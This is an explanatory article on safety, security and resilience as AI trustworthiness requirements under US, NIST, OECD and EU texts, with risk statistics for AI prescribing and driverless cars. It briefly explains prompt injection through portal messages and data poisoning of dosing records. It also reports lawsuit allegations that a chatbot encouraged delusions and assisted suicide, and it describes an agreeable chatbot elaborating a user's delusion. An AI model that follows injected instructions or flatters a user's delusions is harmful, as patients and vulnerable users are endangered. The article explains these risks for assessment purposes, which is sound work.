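# Safe, Secure and Resilient AI Systems as a Trustworthiness Requirement

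## What the requirement says and the terms it uses

Safety, security and resilience are three properties that governments and standards bodies look for in an artificial intelligence (AI) system before they call it trustworthy. US federal policy has grouped the three since December 2020, when President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which covers how federal agencies should use AI. Principle (d) of the order's nine principles, titled "Safe, secure, and resilient", requires agencies to ensure "the safety, security, and resiliency of their AI applications". This includes resilience against "systematic vulnerabilities, adversarial manipulation, and other malicious exploitation".

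The order does not define the three words. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, defined them later in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. The chapter takes several of the definitions from an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through protections against unauthorised access and use. A resilient system can withstand adverse events, degrade in an orderly way when necessary, and return to normal function. Several of the same documents also use the word "robust" for a system that maintains its level of performance under varied circumstances and so does not need to recover.

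The wording of principle (d) looks a little odd given these definitions, because its clause about attackers is attached to resilience, while most engineers would expect to find it under security. Other principles in the order cover some related matters. Principle (c) covers accuracy and reliability, and principle (g) covers regular testing and the means to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended.

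### Whom the order binds, and whether it is still in force

The order binds civilian federal agencies. It excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, which have their own principles, as well as AI in national security systems, AI research and development, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. It applies to both old and new systems, including those that contractors build for an agency or that an agency buys. Each agency had to inventory its non-classified AI uses every year. If a use was inconsistent with the order, the agency had 120 days to produce a plan to fix or retire it.

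Only the executive branch can enforce principle (d). Section 10(c) rules out any right that a person could enforce in court against the government, so someone injured by an unsafe federal system cannot sue under the principle, though other laws may offer a remedy. The principle affects private companies only as suppliers to the government.

Executive Order 13960 is easily confused with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", which President Joe Biden signed. A January 2025 order in the Federal Register (2025) refers to Biden's order as already revoked. Executive Order 13960 appears to be still in force, because the second Trump administration has continued to rely on it. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued the memorandum *Accelerating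 Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It directs agencies to apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact AI", meaning AI that could have significant effects once in use, and to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". A footnote lists Executive Order 13960 among the laws and policies consistent with these requirements. Three months later, the White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* presented Trump's new rules on buying AI models as "Building on Executive Order 13960". OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also cites the 2020 order. None of these documents formally confirms that the order is valid, but an administration does not normally build on an order it considers invalid.

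### Four texts, four groupings

Other authorities address much the same topics but group them differently. NIST's voluntary framework, written for organisations of any size in any sector, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. "Safe" is one characteristic, "secure and resilient" is another, and robustness falls under "valid and reliable".

Many governments have endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* applies to a system's whole lifecycle. It covers normal use, foreseeable misuse and "other adverse conditions", and it calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The principles are part of an OECD Recommendation, which carries political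 weight but has no legal force.

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, is the only one of the four texts that binds private companies directly. Its Article 15 sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and machinery. The provider must meet these requirements. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based.

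| Text | How it groups the properties | Does it bind, and whom? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960, principle (d) | Safe, secure and resilient together | Yes: US civilian federal agencies | Apparently in force |
| NIST framework | Safe; secure and resilient | No: voluntary for any organisation | Under revision |
| OECD Principle 1.4 | Robustness, security and safety | No: a recommendation to governments that endorse it | Current |
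| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Yes: providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | In law; check start dates against the 2026 amendments |

The four texts disagree less than their headings suggest. The OECD's title omits resilience, but the OECD explains robustness as the ability to "withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks", which covers much of what NIST calls resilience. Article 15's title also omits the word, but its text requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible against errors and faults, and resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs or performance. It treats backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The article's title leaves out safety because safety runs through the whole Act; Article 9, for example, requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental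 rights. A compliance officer who matched the four texts by heading would therefore find gaps that do not exist, and might wrongly assume that the OECD and NIST mean the same thing by "robust". The headings also do not settle whether safety, security and resilience are one requirement or three.

None of the four texts sets a numerical threshold, and this matters more for practice than the groupings do. Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The OECD's test is whether a system poses "unreasonable" safety or security risks, and it leaves governments to work out how far existing law, such as consumer protection, already answers that. The 2020 order has no threshold at all. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment and warns that organisations will usually face trade-offs between the characteristics. It also describes trustworthiness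 as only as strong as its weakest characteristic, which means that high accuracy does not make up for poor security.

NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), according to a notice on the document. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those removals would not change the definitions of safe, secure or resilient, though the revision could go further than the plan instructed.

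Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively, and amendments to the Act followed in 2026. Many guides still print the original dates, so a provider should take the date for its type of system from the amended regulation.

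### "Super intelligence" in recent US documents

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term has the same scope as the old one. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines SI by reference to the existing statutory definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. That definition includes modest software. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds, so a reader who applies that sense to a federal security guideline will badly misjudge what it covers.

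The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, notes that statutes, regulations, contracts and earlier presidential actions keep their wording until someone amends them. Executive Order 13960 is one of those earlier actions. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, warns organisations that they will have to manage two sets of terms, which may coincide in some legal settings and differ in others. NIST has already switched to "SI". Its draft guide to attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), came out on 9 November and is open for comment until 18 December. The draft continues an earlier series that NIST labelled "AI 100-2", but it discusses "SI systems", and a NIST (2026) bulletin describes its focus as attacks on "Agentic SI Systems".

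### Models, systems and agents

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a veterans' hospital uses AI to suggest drug doses. The hospital falls under the 2020 order because it belongs to a civilian agency.

The system's central component is a model, which turns an input (here a patient's record) into an output (a suggested dose). A modern model consists largely of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. A large language model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on many examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Because no programmer writes the dosing rules, no one can check them by reading the code. This way of building models also creates security risks, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and tampering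 with the training examples may change what it learns.

The AI system includes the model, the software around it, the records that feed it, and the screen on which a doctor reads the result. All four texts apply their requirements to systems or applications. This is reasonable because a model that performs well in tests can still be part of a system that shows the doctor the wrong patient's dose.

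An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as produce answers. If the hospital's model only displays a suggestion, a doctor can catch an error before it affects the patient. If the model can send the order to the pharmacy itself, that check is lost unless someone adds another.

### Hazards and threats

Safety engineers and security engineers grew up in different trades, and each trade brought its own words.

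Harm is injury to people, such as an overdose, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a model's tendency to confuse pounds with kilograms when a record omits the unit. A hazard can exist for years before it harms anyone. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a system that gets a vitamin dose slightly wrong every week may pose less risk than one that gets an insulin dose badly wrong once a year.

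In security, a threat is a person, group or event that could do damage by exploiting a weakness, such as a thief who wants patient records. A vulnerability is the weakness itself. If the dosing model reads messages that patients type into an online portal, anyone with a portal account can control part of its input, which is a vulnerability even if nobody ever exploits it. A security control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. A login check prevents attacks, an alarm on unusual orders detects them, and a hard cap on the dose an agent may order limits the damage when the first two fail.

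The difference between a hazard and a threat affects how useful a test result is. A hazard can arise without an opponent. If the model errs on one record in a million, and records arrive much as they did in testing, the hospital can estimate how often a patient will be at risk. An attacker looks for the record that fails and submits it as often as he likes, so a security engineer can learn rather little from a low error rate in testing.

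### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists traditionally sort what they protect under three headings, and NIST's definition of a secure AI system relies on them.

Confidentiality means only people with permission can see or copy something. An intruder who copies the hospital model's weights breaches confidentiality, even though the model keeps working and the hospital may not notice.

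Integrity means that data and systems are not altered without authorisation. Data poisoning breaches integrity by planting material in training data to change what a model learns. If someone adds false dosing records to the training data for a hospital's model, the model could recommend too much of one drug.

Availability means that people with permission can use the system when they need it. An attacker who floods the dosing service with long, compute-heavy requests stops the doctors from using it, even if the attacker never reads or alters a record.

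Integrity, the second of these categories, is harder to test in AI systems. In ordinary software, a technician can often test it by comparing a file with a trusted copy, because tampering changes the file. Prompt injection doesn't change the model's files. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a portal message, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Comparing the model's weights with a trusted copy would show no difference, even though the dose is the one the attacker wanted.

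## Safety to individuals: harm and acceptable risk

NIST's definition of a safe system includes the words "defined conditions", so a claim that a system is safe applies only to the users, settings and purposes described for it.

In October 2026, for example, the New York company Nolla Health launched a pilot app in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatment after studying images of the patient's face and a medical history. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot accepts only patients with mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. Those limits are the pilot's defined conditions, so the system could prescribe badly for severe acne and still be safe in NIST's sense, provided it recognises severe acne and refers the patient to a doctor.

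A developer could abuse this feature of the definition, because almost any system is safe under narrow enough conditions. A car that is safe only on dry, empty roads, for example, does little to protect the people who share a street with it. NIST partly closes this gap in its discussion of robustness, where it expects a system to keep potential harm to people low even in unexpected settings. The OECD principle also covers foreseeable misuse. A fair reading of all three is that the conditions should include anything users will predictably do, even if the manual prohibits it.

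The definition also covers danger, which can exist without injury. If the hospital's dosing model recommends ten times the right amount of insulin and a nurse happens to notice, nobody gets hurt, but the model has still put a patient in danger. A hospital that counts only injured patients ignores most of its evidence about whether the model is safe.

Under NIST's definition, a safe system must not endanger life, health, property or the environment. A hiring model that wrongly rejects good candidates denies them jobs but endangers none of these, and NIST deals with that harm under fairness. Psychological harm is a borderline case. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) sorts 66 types of harm and separates psychological and cognitive harm from physical or medical harm. Its psychological and cognitive category contains harm to mental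 health, exploitation of psychological vulnerability, and cognitive manipulation. Harm to mental health fits NIST's list, since depression and psychosis are health conditions. The other two fit only when they lead to illness, injury or lost money. For example, a companion chatbot that persuades a lonely man to stop seeing his friends may wrong him badly without being unsafe in NIST's sense.

Khan and Prithula also rated each category of harm against eleven ethical theories. By their scoring, ten directly condemn physical harm and seven psychological harm, which may help explain why safety standards start with physical harm.

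### Safe and reliable

NIST defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A system can meet this definition and still harm someone if its requirements are incomplete. Suppose a hospital's specification requires the dosing system to use a patient's weight, age and diagnosis, but nobody thinks to include kidney function. For a patient with failing kidneys, the system calculates the dose that the specification calls for, the drug builds up in her blood because her kidneys cannot clear it, and she is poisoned. No component has failed, and a tester who checked the outputs against the specification would find no errors, because the fault is in the specification.

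An unreliable system can still be safe. For example, a dosing system that fails to process half of all records and passes them to a pharmacist is annoying, but it may be quite safe.

A system with reliable software can still hurt people if another part of it fails. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the most serious crashes involving Waymo's robotaxis. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, not because the self-driving software made an error.

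### Why safety means acceptable risk

No medicine, car or hospital is free of risk, and refusing to use one also carries risks. In practice, safety therefore means acceptable risk, which is the combination of probability and severity of harm that a stated authority or community is willing to tolerate. The texts on trustworthy AI do not quantify acceptable risk, but Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quantified it for risks of death in 2001.

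HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. HSE sets the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's wider benefit. It regards risks above these limits as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Below 1 in a million per year, for either group, it treats the risk as "broadly acceptable" and usually wants no further action. Risks in between are "tolerable", provided they are properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically.

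In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain through fires, explosions and carbon monoxide, a risk below HSE's lower line. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped gas safety checks, because the public found those deaths outrageous and the victims were often young tenants. HSE calls its numbers guidelines, and says the upper limits rarely decide a case because most industries do much better. The limits also describe one person's risk, so they don't cover how risk is spread across groups.

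Most decisions about reducing risk concern the middle region, between broadly acceptable and intolerable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn by HSE, summarises the duty as two questions for the operator: what more could you do, and why have you not done it? Cost justifies leaving out a measure only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance values a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices and mentions a suggested maximum cost-to-benefit ratio of 10 for risks close to the intolerable limit.

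If a second, independent check on each dose at the hospital would prevent one death every ten years, its benefit would be worth £165,000 a year. The hospital could reasonably refuse a check that cost more than that if the multiplier were 1, but it would have to pay up to £1.65 million a year if the multiplier were 10. HSE's framework thus combines two moral ideas that often conflict. The upper limit protects each individual no matter how much everyone else gains, while most decisions below it depend on weighing costs against benefits, with extra weight given to safety.

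### What a clean record shows

Applying any such limit requires an estimate of the probability of harm. Often the only evidence is a short record in which nothing has gone wrong yet. The rule of three is a simple statistical tool for this situation.

Suppose that every case has the same unknown probability p of failure and that the cases are independent of one another. The probability of n cases in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a clean run unlikely, so the useful quantity is the largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

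(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So:

p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in n cases, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

Both assumptions matter. If a flaw affects every patient with a certain skin tone, testing a hundred patients without that skin tone will not reveal it. The rule is also of little help with attackers, who choose the case that fails.

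Nolla's pilot reduces physician supervision at two points, and the rule of three can be used to gauge how much evidence will be available at each. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two licensed physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. For up to 500 patients in the next stage, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. Nolla may move to the next stage only if there is 95% agreement between the system and physicians, no serious adverse events have occurred, and the state has approved in writing.

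If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the upper bound on the rate is 3%. If none of 500 does, the bound is 0.6%, or about 1 in 167. These bounds are loose. If the system's prescribing caused a serious reaction in 1 patient in 1,000, a group of 500 patients would still show no such reaction about 61% of the time.

Even the 3% bound is somewhat favorable to the system, because two doctors can stop a bad prescription during the first stage. A clean record there reflects the combined performance of the doctors and the AI. Patients first receive prescriptions without prior approval in the second stage. If the 500 cases include the original 100, only 400 test the system on its own, and the bound becomes 0.75%.

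The agreement rate is probably the more informative measure early on, because it shows what the system would have prescribed without the doctors. It is also uncertain in a sample this small. If doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%.

How Nolla counts agreement will also matter. In a separate Utah pilot that began in January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended in its first five months. When a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, the share that at least one of the two found appropriate rose to 97%. Doctronic would therefore fail a 95% target by the first count and pass it by the second. ICT&health's *AI autonomously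 prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* adds that nobody had reported an adverse event linked to the Doctronic system, though how reassuring that is depends on the number of patients.

None of this makes Utah's decision unreasonable. Risk depends on both the severity and the probability of harm, and the pilot controls severity much better than it measures probability. Treating mild acne with topical creams is unlikely to cause severe harm, whereas a bound of 0.6% on serious harm would be alarming for a system that prescribed opioids. The state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes certain rules for the company for twelve months and states that this does not endorse its technology. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's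 outputs cause, so a patient who suffers such harm can still sue.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars have produced far more data than AI prescribing, but their worst outcome is much rarer. About 1.09 people die on US roads for every 100 million vehicle miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that (by the rule of three, 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). Showing that it is ten times safer would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

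Waymo's published mileage for its five metropolitan areas totals about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, almost the required distance. But the rule of three also requires a record without deaths, and Waymo's published category combines deaths with serious injuries. A single death, even one that another driver caused, raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

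Less severe crashes are more common, so their rate can be estimated reliably after less driving. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. That works out to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected under the human benchmark. If the benchmark is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval based on a count of 3 gives a true reduction of between 85% and 99%.

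*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The human baseline comes from state mileage data and police-reported crashes, matched to the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's service. The study compares crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's researchers, who did the study, report an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes but caution that this figure rests on few events.

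In July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reported a similar result from an outside group, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. Their main difficulty was that companies must report even trivial bumps involving automated vehicles to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. About half of human crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read each of the companies' written accounts and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met or might have met that standard.

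Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reported crashes in almost 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, according to the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag. Auto Service World reports the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49. The 95% intervals for these reductions, which allow only for chance in the number of Waymo crashes, are about 60% to 76% for all crashes and about 68% to 90% for injury crashes.

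Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, where differences in what people report to the police may distort the comparison. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have had roughly two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly.

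The companies also wrote the crash descriptions that the IIHS researchers read. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the same kind of federal reports and compared its labels with the reports' structured fields. In 46% of the crashes where those fields listed a police agency, the model labeled the crash not worth reporting because the narrative never mentioned the police. Omissions like that would make Waymo's crash rate look lower than it is, but they are unlikely to reverse the result. If the IIHS team had missed as many crashes as it found, Waymo's rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human rate.

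Jang also found that the injury figures need careful interpretation because about half of the driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger to injure. Among the more serious crashes in Jang's sample, which covers all operators, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. Including only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. This hardly matters for pedestrians, but passengers should expect a smaller benefit than the headline figures suggest.

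Some evidence points the other way. Jang describes a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) that matched 2,100 accidents of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 accidents of human-driven ones. The automated group did better in most situations, but its accidents were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn and dusk and about twice as frequent during turns. The study is weaker evidence about robotaxis than the IIHS figures are, because it mixed driverless cars with cars that only assist a human driver.

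Neither the IIHS study nor the paper by Kusano and colleagues shows that driverless cars in general are safe. Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and the IIHS comparison left out freeways because Waymo did not then carry passengers on them. Other systems can perform much worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested, and it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate.

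### Whether the average driver is the right standard

Critics object that beating the average human driver is a poor achievement. Streetsblog NYC (2026), a news site about streets and transport, called the human driver a "way too low" bar in its headline on the IIHS results. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a system could beat it and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver.

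HSE's numbers lend the objection some support. A person who travels 10,000 miles a year at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles faces a risk of death of about 1 in 9,200 per year. This estimate is rough because the rate divides all crash deaths, including those of pedestrians, by the miles that vehicles travel. The risk of ordinary American driving is therefore close to the level above which HSE would call an imposed risk unacceptable, so a driverless car that matched it could still be a bad thing to impose on a neighbourhood.

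Defenders can reply that Waymo also beats a stricter standard, human drivers in the newest cars, which have automatic braking and similar aids. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Older cars therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage. Bad drivers might still explain part of it, since some people with new cars also drive drunk.

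Another reply is that the right comparison is with whatever the driverless car replaces. If it replaces a random sample of human driving, including drunk driving, a car that is safer than average prevents injuries even if it drives worse than a careful person. This seems correct, though someone who takes a robotaxi instead of the train replaces a very safe trip with a less safe one.

The average driver is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to allow driverless cars at all, but a poor one for judging whether their makers have done enough. Under HSE's approach, a company that had cut crashes by 68% would still be failing in its duty if it left out a cheap improvement that would prevent more of them.

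### Chatbots and the state of the user

Whether a chatbot's output is harmless or deadly can depend on who reads it. A nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is fatal needs the answer for her work, but the same answer could help a suicidal teenager die. The user's state of mind is therefore one of the system's operating conditions, and the provider usually cannot observe it.

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. Tech Policy Press reported in October, in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI", that the states allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints say that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections"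 and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. A court may reject the states' allegations.

If the claims are true, the harms fit NIST's definition fairly well. Delusions and bad medical advice endanger health, and suicide and violence endanger life, so the list covers psychological harm without a loose reading. It is harder to say what the defined conditions were. OpenAI could say that a chatbot is safe for a healthy adult who uses it sensibly, but a company that presents its product as safe for children has included children in those conditions, along with their moods and crises.

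The allegation about delusions also shows how a chatbot can be reliable but unsafe. A developer might require a chatbot to be agreeable and to build on whatever the user proposes, which makes for pleasant conversation with most users. But if a user falsely believes that his neighbours are poisoning him, a chatbot that meets this requirement will build on the delusion, for example by helping him work out how they are doing it.

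A regulator would learn rather little about the risk to vulnerable users from a chatbot's average rate of harmful replies. Suppose a chatbot replies dangerously in 1 of every 100 conversations with a suicidal user and never to anyone else, and that 1 conversation in 1,000 is with a suicidal user. The overall rate is then 1 in 100,000. A tester who sampled 1,000 ordinary conversations would find nothing wrong 99% of the time, yet in a billion conversations the chatbot would give about 10,000 dangerous replies. Testers learn more by simulating vulnerable users. By the rule of three, 300 such conversations without a dangerous reply would put the rate for those users below 1% with about 95% confidence, as long as the simulations resemble real people in distress. That is a large assumption, because real conversations can go on for weeks.

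HSE's guidance for chemical sites let inspectors demand more spending on safety where children, elderly people or hospital patients lived nearby, because they are harder to evacuate and more easily hurt. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a provider with many young users would have to do more to keep them safe. Utah's acne pilot can exclude people who don't meet its conditions because it verifies identity, admits only adults and refers difficult cases to a doctor. A general chatbot is open to nearly everyone, so its provider must either detect when a user is in danger, which it will sometimes get wrong, or answer everyone as though they might be, which means refusing a nurse who has a legitimate question.

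## Safety to communities: harm beyond the single case

A system can meet a limit on individual risk for every person and still kill many people. *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an engineering textbook from TU Delft, gives the example of a car whose technical faults have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone. A buyer might accept that risk. If 1,000 people buy the car, the faults kill about one person a century, but if 10 million people buy it, they kill about 100 people a year, although each owner's risk is the same.

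Adding up deaths measures the scale of harm but leaves out the connections between victims. A community is a group of people who share something, such as a place, an identity, an institution or a resource. Harm to a community includes the harm to each member, but it also depends on which members are hurt, how many are hurt at once, and what happens to the things they share.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) distinguishes harm to individuals, to groups or communities, and to society. Its example of group harm is discrimination against part of the population, and its examples of societal harm are damage to democratic participation and educational access. NIST's definition of safety is narrower than these categories and excludes some harm to groups, such as most discrimination in hiring.

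### What a total leaves out

Harm can fall mainly on one group. Suppose the hospital's dosing model, used across a region, injures 100 of a million patients a year. The average risk is 1 in 10,000. If all 100 come from a group of 1,000 patients with failing kidneys, that group's risk is 1 in 10. HSE accepts that a low average risk can cause public concern if it falls unfairly on vulnerable groups.

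Injuries that happen at the same time can also be worse than the same injuries spread over time. A hospital that can treat ten overdoses in a month may be unable to treat ten in an hour, so some patients die of overdoses that doctors would normally reverse.

NIST warns that the communities an AI system may harm "are not always direct users". For example, a pedestrian hit by a driverless car did not choose the car, cannot stop using it, and won't appear in a company's records of customer complaints.

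The harm may fall on a shared resource or institution. If thousands of AI assistants call an emergency line whenever their users report mild symptoms, ambulances arrive later for everybody, even though no single call injures anyone. Incident counts tend to miss this sort of damage. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the severity of reported AI incidents, states that its scale does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

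### Two systems with the same expected harm

Two AI systems in a country of 50 million people could each cause an average of 100 injuries a year in very different ways. The first occasionally gives bad medical advice and injures about 100 people a year in unrelated cases across the country. The second controls the water supply of a town of 20,000. It has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a failure that would injure 10,000 residents, so its expected harm is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 injuries a year.

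The advice system gives each person in the country a 1 in 500,000 risk of injury per year, while the water system gives each resident of the town a risk of 1 in 200 and everyone else no risk. An inspector would see the advice system injure between about 80 and 120 people in most years, but would have a 90% chance of seeing no injuries from the water system in a decade. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without a failure to show that the water system's yearly probability of failure is below 1%.

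Safety engineers compare such systems with a frequency-severity curve, called an FN curve when severity is measured in deaths. The curve plots F(N), the yearly frequency of events that hurt N or more people, against N.

| Injuries in a single event | Advice system | Water system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 100 times a year | Once in 100 years |
| 2 or more | Never | Once in 100 years |
| 10,000 or more | Never | Once in 100 years |
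| More than 10,000 | Never | Never |

The expected number of injuries is the sum of F(N) over all values of N, because an event that injures k people counts once at every N from 1 to k. The sum is 100 for both the advice system (100 × 1) and the water system (0.01 × 10,000). The areas under the two curves are therefore equal, but the water system's curve extends much further to the right, where regulators set stricter limits.

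The two systems differ partly because the water system puts all its risk on one town. To separate this from the effect of many injuries at once, suppose the failure were equally likely to hit any one of 2,500 such towns. Each person's risk would then be 1 in 500,000, the same as with the advice system. The frequency-severity curve would not change, and the two systems would either both meet an individual risk limit or both exceed it.

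### Limits for large accidents

Britain's HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

The limit is for deaths, so this comparison assumes that 1 in 100 injuries in the example is fatal. The water failure would kill 100 people once in 100 years, which is 50 times as often as HSE's limit allows. The advice system would kill about one person a year, but never 50 at once, so the limit would not apply to it.

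The Dutch criterion for industrial sites, as TU Delft describes it, covers every size of accident. The yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people should not exceed

0.001 / n²

Under the Dutch criterion, a site may therefore have an accident that kills ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. Engineers call this limit risk-averse because an accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times as rare. A risk-neutral limit would require it to be only ten times as rare. The criterion is a reference point, and authorities have to justify the risk whether a site exceeds it or stays below it.

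Experts disagree about whether one accident with 100 deaths should count for more than 100 accidents with one death each. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on major chemical sites, quotes legal advice that decisions about cost should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But in guidance for inspectors that has since been withdrawn, HSE reported that research had questioned mathematical formulas that give large accidents extra weight, and it preferred expected deaths as the measure. According to the thesis *How safe is safe enough?*, Dutch industrial policy gives large accidents extra weight, while the country's cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count every death equally.

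The best reason to give extra weight to disasters with many deaths is that they do further damage, such as overwhelming a hospital or closing a school. An assessor who can estimate that damage directly should add it to the total and count each death once, because squaring the number of deaths as well would count the damage twice. If nobody can estimate it, a steeper limit is a crude but reasonable substitute.

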